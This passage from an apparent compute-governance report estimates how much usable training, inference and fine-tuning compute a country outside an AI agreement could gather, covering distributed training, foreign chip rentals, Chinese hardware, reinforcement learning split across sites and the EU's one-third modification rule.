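Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle to training over the internet is gathering enough chips. It looked at Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and at its peak was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. A network that fast could do a run of only about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and a similar investment in AI chips could support a run of 3e27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could become much larger but are unlikely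 to reach the frontier this decade.

### What lowers multi-site efficiency

Adding sites makes the compute less effective because each copy of the model trains on a smaller share of the data between exchanges, and the copies drift apart. If every eightfold increase in sites cuts effectiveness by a factor of 1.5, the compute needed for a frontier run rises as follows. The DiLoCo rows exclude time lost to communication.

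| Arrangement | Multi-site efficiency | H100e for 1e27 FLOP of useful work in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | 100 percent | 160,000 |
| 23 sites with dedicated fibre | 95 percent | 170,000 |
| 8 sites using DiLoCo | 67 percent | 240,000 |
| 64 sites using DiLoCo | 44 percent | 360,000 |

By the same rule, Epoch AI calculates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one campus. These figures are rough because the tests behind them used at most eight copies of fairly small models, and the penalty was still shrinking at the largest model size. For eight sites, the Google results suggest an efficiency well above 67 percent, but nobody has published a test on a model of frontier size.

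The bandwidth between sites determines how long chips wait for data. In Google's simulation, eight data centres training a 5-billion-parameter model the ordinary way needed 198 gigabits a second to keep their chips busy about 95 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needed 0.84 gigabits a second. Traffic grows with model size, so a frontier model would need far more bandwidth under either method, but DiLoCo would still need less than a hundredth as much as ordinary training.

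Memory limits which sites can take part, because each site in a DiLoCo run has to hold a complete copy of the model. For Llama 3.1, that takes about 80 H100s. Sites with less memory have to train a smaller model or keep moving data on and off the chips, which takes time. Covenant-72B's software moved some data this way in every round.

Groups of chips that run slower than the rest are the other common cause of lost time. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained one model on eight groups of Google chips from two generations. The slowest group ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10 percent of random variation. When the coordinator waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work for only 84 percent of the available time. When it waited for just one, the chips never stopped, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the short grace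 period, the chips stayed busy and the score recovered to 37.0. A holdout with both old and new chips could therefore use them in one run with little loss, at least for small models.

Splitting a run can even save time when hardware fails often. Google simulated 150,000 chips that each failed once a year on average, a deliberately harsh rate. Useful work took up 88 percent of the time when all the chips were in one group, because each failure interrupted all of them, and 98 percent when they were in eight independent groups. A single campus could divide its chips in the same way, so separate sites have no advantage over a well-run campus in this respect.

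These efficiencies change the earlier comparison between a holdout with one campus of 200,000 H100e, which could finish a frontier run in 72 days, and a holdout with 600,000 H100e spread over 60 sites. If all 60 sites worked together at 45 percent efficiency, roughly what the table implies for that many sites, they would finish the run in 53 days. With dedicated fibre and 95 percent efficiency, they would finish in 25 days. In either case, the second holdout would have the larger gap, provided one developer could use all 60 sites.

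### Whether dispersion defeats rules based on cluster size

Many proposals for governing compute apply only to clusters above a certain size, on the assumption that a large run needs a large cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that new methods weaken this assumption and make it harder for governments to detect a run or shut it down. A run can be large in total even if each participating cluster is small enough to fall outside the rules. The paper also argues that training across many owners has benefits, including less concentration of power and access to private data that its holders would not hand over.

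Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists distributed training among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates it as difficult to reverse. Barnett suggests that governments could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or use their intelligence agencies. Each response has a drawback. For example, monitoring smaller clusters is more intrusive, and a competent adversary might disguise its traffic.

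Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even when all their sites are counted together, and governments can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and they could share that information to catch a customer who splits a run among several providers. Heim and Pilz also think secret construction is unlikely, because the sites would still be large and laying fibre between them would be conspicuous.

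Their reply is convincing for large data centres with dedicated fibre. Each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would draw hundreds of megawatts and be visible in satellite images. The world's AI compute is also still concentrated in large data centres. A shortage of chips has so far limited volunteers' training runs over the internet more than any rule has.

The argument about fibre has weakened since Transformer published the article, when the largest DiLoCo model it could cite had 10 billion parameters. Google has since trained across four regions without building new links, and reinforcement learning, as the article warned, may need even less communication than pre-training. A frontier model would still need much more bandwidth than Google's test used, but large data centres may already have enough, in which case there would be no construction to see.

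Heim and Pilz's plan relies heavily on cloud providers telling a government who their large customers are, which a holdout's providers have no duty to do. Even willing providers see only part of a run that uses several of them, and each one's billing records cover only its own machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but is less accurate when the training is spread across providers.

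Dispersion therefore weakens rules that count chips by cluster more than rules that count them by owner or customer. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold. For a holdout, members could use export and sales records to estimate how many chips each owner has, though the records would miss smuggled and locally made chips. Members would have no such records for customers, and a developer that rented from several owners would not stand out in any owner's total.

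## Accelerator-months a developer can actually use

The third measure of the gap counts only the accelerator-months that one developer can use without interruption, because sixty linked sites are no use to a developer if other customers have already rented them. Installed capacity, by contrast, includes every chip in the racks, whoever is using it.

A short interruption matters little, because developers regularly save the state of a training run and can resume from the last copy. Permanently losing the chips halfway through is much worse, so how long a developer can keep the chips matters as much as how many it has.

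A frontier run of 1e27 FLOP takes about 480,000 accelerator-months, or 160,000 H100e for three months. Running 40,000 H100e for twelve months or 20,000 for two years would supply the same total compute. If these options were also equivalent in practice, a patient developer could train a frontier model with a small fraction of the chips that the leaders use.

### Fewer chips for longer

A developer can make up for having fewer accelerators by training for longer only up to a point, mainly because training methods improve during the run. The developer with 20,000 H100e would need 24 months if it started today. If it waits a year, and the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold in that time, the run will take only eight months. The developer then finishes in month 20, four months earlier than if it hadn't waited.

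A run is therefore too long if waiting would get the developer to the same point sooner. The limit depends on the yearly improvement, which is how many times further the same budget goes after a year:

longest useful run = 12 months ÷ natural logarithm of the yearly improvement

Epoch AI estimates that each year methods improve threefold and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Together these make a 4.05-fold yearly improvement, which limits the longest useful run to 8.6 months. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, partly because methods could be improving anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year. Growing budgets shorten the limit because a developer that waits can buy more chips. If budgets doubled every year, the limit would be 5.7 months. Epoch AI leaves this effect out of its main estimate because developers can add newly bought chips to a run that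 has already started.

Leading developers are close to the limit on training time. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit is soft. For a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed finishing date, a twelve-month run achieves about 94 percent of what a run of the ideal length would, by the same formula. An 18-month run achieves 70 percent and a two-year run 46 percent. So if a developer can get only 40,000 H100e, using them for a year is sensible, though the result would be worse than from using 160,000 H100e for three months. To finish on the same day, the longer run has to start nine months earlier, with older methods, and its model would be about as good as one from a three-month run with a little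 under half the compute. The loss is smaller if the developer can adopt some new methods during the run.

Longer training runs are worthwhile when progress is slower. A holdout that can't import new chips doesn't benefit from better hardware, so only improvements in methods limit how long a run is worthwhile. If an agreement also slowed research, that limit would be even longer. The table shows how few chips would then be enough for 480,000 accelerator-months.

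| Yearly improvement | Longest useful run | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods 3 times, hardware 1.35 times | 8.6 months | 56,000 |
| Methods 3 times, no new hardware | 10.9 months | 44,000 |
| Methods 2 times, hardware 1.35 times | 12.1 months | 40,000 |
| Methods 2 times, no new hardware | 17.3 months | 28,000 |
| Methods 1.5 times, no new hardware | 29.6 months | 16,000 |

This weakens the earlier claim that holdouts with fewer than 43,000 H100e in total can't host a 1e27 FLOP training run, which assumed nine months at 50 percent utilisation. If methods improve only twofold a year and there is no new hardware, the minimum falls to about 22,000 H100e. An agreement that slows AI progress should therefore set a lower limit on uncovered compute than one that doesn't.

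Memory also limits how far a developer can make up for having fewer chips by training longer, but only at much smaller chip counts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). At 16 bytes each, they take up about 45 terabytes during training, as much memory as 560 H100s have. A developer with 40,000 chips has about 70 times that many.

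Hardware failures disrupt the smaller, longer run less. If each chip fails once a year, the harsh rate in Google's simulation, a cluster of 160,000 chips has a failure about every three minutes and one of 40,000 about every 13. Both runs have about 40,000 failures in total, but each failure in the smaller cluster holds up a quarter as many chips. Repairs and spare parts are more likely to be the difficulty for a long run in a holdout. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can fix them.

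### From installed chips to available ones

Some chips in the sales figures are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 12 to 16 million were in operation. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported a delay of about three months between delivery and first revenue, but by the end of that year it reported a delay of only weeks.

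The chips that are running have many users. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is 38 percent of the total if 16 million were running. OpenAI, probably the largest user, had about 11 percent. The chips these five didn't use probably went to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models, and uses such as video generation, robotics and social media recommender systems.

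If a holdout had 1 percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 and divided them in the same proportions as the world does, its largest developer would have very few for training.

| What to count | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips sold to the holdout | 200,000 |
| Chips running, if the delay is three months | 160,000 |
| The largest developer's chips, at OpenAI's share | 17,000 |
| The part it uses for research and training, at OpenAI's share | 8,700 |

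Over nine months, 8,700 H100e provide 78,000 accelerator-months, about a sixth of a frontier run. All 160,000 running chips would provide 1.4 million, enough for three runs. A given holdout could have any amount between these, depending on whether one company or the government can claim the chips. Compute in a small country with one large AI company could well be more concentrated than in the world as a whole.

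Contracts determine how quickly the division can change. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for years. A newcomer can't rent those chips at any price unless OpenAI gives them up. A developer also may not control every chip that runs its models. Cloud companies host some of those models for their own customers, and the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research.

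A single deal can also free a large block of chips. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, it gained about 300,000 H100e of capacity that xAI had built for its own use, almost twice what a 90-day frontier run needs. Epoch AI puts the price, which includes part of Colossus 2, at up to $15 billion a year. Members of an agreement therefore can't assume that a holdout's chips are unavailable just because they are in use today.

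ChinaTalk added up workloads to estimate how much of China's installed compute is in use. Chatbots, business software, recommender systems, surveillance and other inference would keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Providers need about 431,000 installed to handle that work, because demand varies over the day and they keep some chips spare. Training adds another 128,000. The total of roughly 560,000 is a fifth of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk thinks China can use at home and abroad.

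The other four-fifths would then be in transit, in clusters still starting up, idle between runs or in reserve. This estimate is weak because ChinaTalk assumed the one-fifth figure, based on conversations and common practice, and then used it to calculate the total. If 10 percent of the chips were in use, the same workloads would imply a total of 5.6 million H100e, and if 30 percent were, 1.9 million. The total does agree with ChinaTalk's separate count of chips, which gives it some support. If the estimate is roughly right, China has many chips that a determined government could use without taking any away from existing users.

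ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese training uses about 300 million H100e-hours a year, or 410,000 accelerator-months, which is less than a single run of 1e27 FLOP would need. It started from DeepSeek-V3's published chip-hours, raised them by half to allow for under-reporting, and guessed how many runs of various sizes other developers carry out. One developer with all of this compute for nine months would have more than enough for two frontier runs. But the estimate spreads most of the training over five major companies, ten middle-sized ones and five state or military bodies. An equal share of the pool would be 6,400 H100e.

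Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, similarly argued that Huawei's chips were insufficient for a leading model, even though together they could theoretically do 1e28 FLOP in a year, ten times the largest runs of 2026. Their reasons were that dozens of developers shared the chips, much of the capacity went to inference, and large Huawei clusters had low utilisation. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated to 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones, or roughly 10,000 H100e.

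### Renting in both directions

A holdout's data centres may mainly serve foreign customers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects much of Southeast Asia's new compute to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. A Malaysian developer would have to compete with those tenants for chips in its own country. Chips under local control can also serve foreign users. DeepSeek, for example, answers requests from its many foreign users on servers in China, which takes up chips there that could otherwise train models.

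A holdout's developers can also use chips in other countries, which a count of the chips in its own territory would miss. Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. These are equivalent to about 37,500 H100e and, over nine months, would supply about 70 percent of the compute for a frontier run. If Japan belonged to an agreement, the provider would have to report such a run even if China did not belong.

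Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese developers rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. The lower figure is the sum of the rentals that reporters have documented. For the upper figure, King began with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, and removing what American frontier developers use left 11 million. King then sorted through Nvidia's remaining customers and put the amount for rent at about 9 million.

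The range is wide because its two ends measure different things. Nine million is what Chinese companies could rent if nobody else in the world rented anything, so it is a hardly plausible ceiling. The 670,000 figure counts only deals that journalists have found. King thinks the truth is probably near the lower end if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million, which allows for undiscovered rentals, is consistent with that. Even 670,000 would add about 60 percent to the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies are on record as owning.

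The delay in sending signals over long distances probably wouldn't stop Chinese developers from using these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suspects it would. Nearly all the traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same data centre, and a developer thousands of kilometres away only needs to send in the data and instructions and collect the finished model. Carnegie Endowment says that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. The Information reported that Nvidia chips rented abroad were also decisive in developing Kimi K3 (cited in Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Rules on exporting Chinese users' data may be a greater obstacle than distance.

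*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all access to rented computing abroad. If its pace depended only on compute, at least half of its usable chips would be outside China. However, a company facing new restrictions has reasons to describe them as harmful.

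Developers also react before restrictions arrive. A week before the US rule of November 2026 took effect, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were asking data centres abroad to reserve chips for them and that smaller AI developers were considering doing the same. An agreement that announces its KYC duties long in advance would give developers who want to avoid them time to sign contracts in holdouts. Suppliers can limit this by controlling who rents the chips. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners face a quota reserving 51 percent for non-Chinese customers.

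### Chips that cannot replace one another

An accelerator-month on one kind of chip can do as much work as several on another, and converting to H100e corrects for only part of the difference. Cunningham compared Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell model, with Huawei's Ascend 910C and the newer 950DT. The GB300 has about twice the memory of either Ascend chip and delivers three to five times as much inference. In large training runs it does eight to ten times as much work, because those runs depend more than inference does on arithmetic speed and on constant communication across the cluster.

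The standard conversion to H100e counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.5 and a 910C as 0.77, a ratio of just over three. If Cunningham is right about training, this conversion overstates the 910C by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The Ulanqab campus, at 123,000 H100e, would then do the training work of only 40,000 to 50,000 H100s, and a frontier run there would take ten to twelve months. Cunningham's ratios come from a hardware model backed by few direct measurements, so they may change as Huawei's software improves.

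The best evidence on training with Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. In June 2026 it announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. A year earlier, Huawei's published training runs had used several thousand.

LongCat's size makes the run sound larger than it was. The model consists of many specialised sub-networks, and on average only 48 billion of its parameters work on each token. With 35 trillion tokens of training text, that comes to:

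6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1e25 FLOP

This is a hundredth of the largest runs of 2026. Meituan did not name its chips, but it said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham infers they were probably Huawei's 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar. Cunningham estimates that the run took 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on the whole cluster, assuming 30 percent utilisation and the loss of 25 to 60 percent of the time to failures and restarts.

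Meituan says the run finished without rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. It has not published the utilisation, failure rate or actual duration, so the run's efficiency is unknown. Third-party tests place LongCat level with smaller commercial models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

Meituan's LongCat run shows that Chinese chips can train large models. By Cunningham's estimate, it took about 56,000 accelerator-months. H100s training in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation would need about 4,800 for the same run. At LongCat's efficiency, a frontier run of 1e27 FLOP would occupy Meituan's cluster for more than nine years. A holdout with only chips of this class would need about 650,000 of them to finish it within 8.6 months, slightly more than all the 910Bs that ChinaTalk counts in China.

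A developer willing to trail the leaders could manage with far fewer chips. Cunningham estimates that pre-training Kimi K3, which Western commentators have called frontier-class, took only about 2.4e25 FLOP. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so the estimate assumes the same amount as LongCat. About 27,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips could do such a run in 90 days. Cunningham thinks that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of this generation, available for much of a year, could support the whole programme, including experiments.

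Even so, Chinese developers seem to prefer Nvidia for their most important training. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 percent of the 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Developers complained that Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for the main training runs.

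Chips from different makers are also hard to combine because they use different software, number formats and communication systems. ChinaTalk's count includes about 200,000 H100e from nine Chinese makers other than Huawei. On paper, these chips could complete a frontier run in 72 days if they worked as a single uniform cluster. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several makers' chips. In principle, a developer could use a method like DiLoCo to train a separate copy of the model on each maker's chips, if the software for each were reliable enough.

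The weaker chips still help indirectly by handling users' requests, running small experiments and fine-tuning existing models, which frees the best cluster for the main run. A developer with 50,000 good chips and 100,000 poor ones might therefore get far more training out of the good ones than a developer that must also serve customers on its good chips.

Developers can also train models on chips made for other purposes. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and other Chinese companies have recently trained models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia chips made for desktop computers. Estimates based on sales of data-centre chips are likely to miss these chips, so a holdout may have more usable compute than its recorded total suggests.

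## Gaps for running, fine-tuning and copying models

If a holdout's developers can't gather 480,000 accelerator-months for a frontier run, they can still run a model that somebody else trained, train it further, or use another model's answers to improve their own. These uses place different demands on chips, so compute that looks harmless when measured against one use can matter a great deal for another.

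### Running a model

The chips running a model need to hold all its parameters in memory. Training Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes about 45 terabytes of memory. Running it at 8 bits per parameter takes only 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 35 H100s, because the chips no longer store the gradients and running averages used in training. The chips also need room for the text each user is working on, so 48 H100s, or six ordinary servers, is a reasonable allowance for one copy. Several copies fit in one of Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks.

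The copies don't exchange data with one another, so they can be in different buildings or different countries. They can also be far from the user, because 10,000 kilometres of fibre adds only 50 milliseconds each way to an answer that takes several seconds to generate.

Take the earlier holdout with 50,000 H100e, and suppose all its chips are H100s running Kimi K3. The number of AI agents it could support (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) follows in four steps:

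1. At 48 chips per copy, the holdout can run about 1,000 copies.
2. On one day in early 2025, DeepSeek served its users with an average of about 1,800 H800s, which generated 168 billion tokens. That is about 1,070 tokens a second per chip, including the time the chips spent reading requests. DeepSeek's model used 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Cunningham's estimate of Kimi K3's training compute implies about 110 billion, so the same chip would generate about 350 tokens a second.
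3. At that speed, 50,000 chips generate 17.5 million tokens a second, or 1.5 trillion a day.
4. If each agent generates 50 tokens a second, the holdout can support 350,000 agents at once.

This estimate could easily be off by a factor of three. Agents often work with very long texts, which slows the chips down. But they also spend time waiting for other software, and developers have found faster ways to serve models since early 2025.

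Suppose the holdout's 50,000 chips are at 50 unconnected sites with 1,000 chips each. Each site can hold 20 copies of the model, so the total is still about 1,000 copies, but a frontier training run at any one site would take 40 years.

For inference, the relevant measure is therefore total uncovered capacity minus what other customers are using. There is no threshold like the 160,000 H100e for a frontier run. A group that rented 480 H100s could run ten copies of a model and more than 3,000 agents. Members who worry about large numbers of agents attacking computer systems would have to decide how many agents are too many, then calculate how many chips it would take to run them.

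### Chips for inference

DeepSeek's reported plans show how large a site for inference alone can be. TechNode, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. It would use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site would be in Ulanqab, have about one gigawatt of power and partially open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project.

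By Huawei's specifications, each chip has 144 gigabytes of memory and does 8-bit calculations about half as fast as an H100, so 160,000 of them equal about 80,000 H100e. Their combined memory could hold nearly 6,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. If each chip generated text half as fast as an H100, the site would support about 560,000 agents.

The stated purpose of such a site gives members little reassurance, because DeepSeek could change how it uses the site without altering the building. Cunningham estimated that 27,000 of these chips could do a pre-training run like Kimi K3's in 90 days, and DeepSeek would have six times as many.

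Some chips are poor at training but good at inference. Generating text depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory, which the H100e unit doesn't measure. *RollArt* (2025) compared H20s, which have slow arithmetic and fast memory, with H800s of the same total cost. The H20s took 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s when the work was mostly generating text. When it was mostly reading long inputs, the H800s took 53 percent as long as the H20s.

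Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, which seemed too small for a frontier run at 32,000 H100e, could match more than 200,000 H100s at generating text if it is full of H20s. It would then have about 210,000 of them, and each one reads its memory somewhat faster than an H100 does. A list of uncovered campuses meant to show inference capacity should therefore give total memory and memory speed alongside H100e.

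A developer can also have enough compute to train a model but too little to serve it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to release the weights within days so that other organisations could host the model on their own chips. Once the weights are out, the developer's inference capacity no longer limits how widely people use the model.

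### Reinforcement learning as a mixture of both

Reinforcement learning has two parts with different hardware needs. The model generates attempts at tasks, which is inference, and is then updated using the scores for those attempts. The update is training in the narrower sense and works best on closely connected chips.

The first part, generating attempts, usually takes more time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which it took about 70 percent, 85 percent and more than 90 percent of each training step. The paper's own figures were lower, at 49 percent for ordinary tasks and 58 percent for tasks with longer reasoning. The range is wide because the share depends on the length of the attempts. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70 percent for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. Attempts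 can now be much longer, and Cursor, which makes AI coding software, reports some that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Developers often generate attempts and update the model on separate chips. In one test with a model of 14 billion parameters, *OrchestrRL* (2026) used 40 H800s for generating and 32 for updating. The updating chips worked on one batch while the others generated the next. This saves time, but the attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which can harm training if that version is too old.

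Once separate chips generate the attempts and update the model, the generating chips don't have to be on the same campus as the others. *ECHO-2* (2026) describes a system that updates the model at one central site and generates attempts at many scattered ones. On models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the system matched the quality of training in one place at substantially lower cost. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, had already trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 using attempts generated on volunteers' machines. These models are tiny by frontier standards, but the amount of data sent between sites suggests that the method would also work for large ones.

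For a model the size of Kimi K3, the central site would have to send 2.8 terabytes of new parameters to the other sites after an update. That takes about 37 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and under four minutes at 100. An attempt of 200,000 tokens takes more than an hour at 50 tokens a second, so the other sites could receive the new parameters while finishing attempts with the old ones. The return traffic is small, because attempts are only text and a few numbers. Ten thousand H100s generating 350 tokens a second each would send back about 0.2 gigabits a second. Pre-training across separate sites needs far more bandwidth or a different training method.

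The next table applies this to the earlier example of a 1e27 FLOP run that is half pre-training and half reinforcement learning. The whole run takes 1.2 million accelerator-months, 960,000 of them for reinforcement learning. If the developer moves all the attempts elsewhere, the campus needs far fewer chips for the remaining work.

| Share of reinforcement learning spent generating attempts | Accelerator-months that can be anywhere | Accelerator-months left for the campus | H100e on the campus for a 90-day run |
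|---|---|---|---|
| None moved elsewhere | 0 | 1.2 million | 400,000 |
| 49 percent | 470,000 | 730,000 | 240,000 |
| 70 percent | 670,000 | 530,000 | 180,000 |
| 90 percent | 860,000 | 340,000 | 110,000 |

These shares come from models much smaller than frontier models, so the last column is only a rough guide. At 70 percent, though, scattered inference chips could supply more than half of the run's accelerator-months, which makes a holdout's inference capacity relevant to training.

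A rule that covers training but exempts inference would also leave a gap. Gholipour and colleagues note that sites generate attempts with the same software they use to serve customers. A developer could run the updates on uncovered chips in a holdout and rent chips for the attempts in member states, from several providers at once. To each provider, the job would look much like running a chatbot.

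A provider that knew what to look for might be able to distinguish reinforcement learning from serving a model to users, because in reinforcement learning new parameters arrive repeatedly and the output goes back to one customer instead of to many users. Providers in member states could be required to report that pattern, but those in non-member states would not be.

### Fine-tuning an existing model

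Further training can take so little compute that no plausible limit on uncovered chips would prevent it. The standard historical example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 2.79 million H800-hours to train. By DeepSeek's published figures, the further training that produced R1 took about 147,000 H800-hours, or about 5 percent as many. That includes 101,000 for an experimental version called R1-Zero.

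R1's further training took about 200 accelerator-months. DeepSeek did nearly all of it on 512 chips, in less than 12 days in total. The 200 accelerator-months exclude failed experiments, so the whole project used more. But even ten times as much would be 2,000 accelerator-months, which 1,000 H100s could supply in two months.

The 2026 case is very different. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's share rose to 85 percent for the next version, Composer 2.5, which is nearly six times the base model's share.

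Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2.5, uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6e24 FLOP. If Cursor's 85 percent share of Composer 2.5's training compute is measured in operations, Cursor's part took about 3.3e25 FLOP, more than was used to train the original GPT-4. On H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, that would take about 16,000 accelerator-months at 40 percent utilisation, or 64,000 at the 10 percent more typical of reinforcement learning.

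A holdout with 1 percent of the world's chips could support such a project. Its largest developer would have the 78,000 accelerator-months calculated earlier, enough for Composer 2.5's further training even at the low utilisation.

Cursor also didn't need its own campus for this. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted platform for reinforcement learning and inference. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes the infrastructure as distributed. The right measure for fine-tuning is therefore the number of accelerator-months one developer can rent. Small projects need so few that a limit would hardly constrain them, but the largest projects now resemble the frontier runs of a few years ago.

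### The EU's one-third rule

When a company modifies a model this heavily, regulators have to decide who is responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. The company then has a provider's duties under the AI Act, such as keeping technical documentation, although for ordinary models these duties cover only the modification.

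If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 1e25 FLOP for originals with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) and a third of 1e23 FLOP for all others.

| Model | Further training as a share of the base | Above one third |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 5 percent, in chip-hours | No |
| Composer 2 | about 300 percent | Yes |
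| Composer 2.5 | about 570 percent | Yes |

R1's share is probably even smaller when measured in operations, because chips do fewer useful operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. R1's further training would have fallen well below the guidelines' limit, even though it turned an ordinary language model into a leading reasoning model. The ratio measures how much compute went into a modification, which is a poor guide to how much the modification improved the model.

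The one-third limit also allows more compute as base models grow. A third of Kimi K2.5's training compute is about 2e24 FLOP, but for a model trained with 1e27 FLOP, a third is 3.3e26 FLOP, about 16 times what was used to train GPT-4. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using just under a third of the original compute, and together use more than the original developer did.

These features may be tolerable in a rule that assigns legal responsibility, but they would be serious flaws in one meant to find large uncovered training jobs. Such a rule would also need a limit in FLOP or accelerator-months. The AI Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market from abroad. But if the work was done in a holdout, the Commission would have to rely largely on the company's own account of the compute used, because the data centre would have no duty to report it.

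### Starting from an open-weight model

A holdout doesn't have to pre-train anything if somebody publishes the weights of a good enough model. Downloading Kimi K3 at 8 bits per parameter would take about six hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matched each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index combining many tests, then counted the days between them. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days before that date, and 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

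| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Other measurements range from a narrow gap to a lag of eight to ten months. Epoch AI finds on its own index an average lag of four months since January 2026. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53.

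The choice of tests accounts for some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. A lag of three months is therefore probably near the short end for general ability. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

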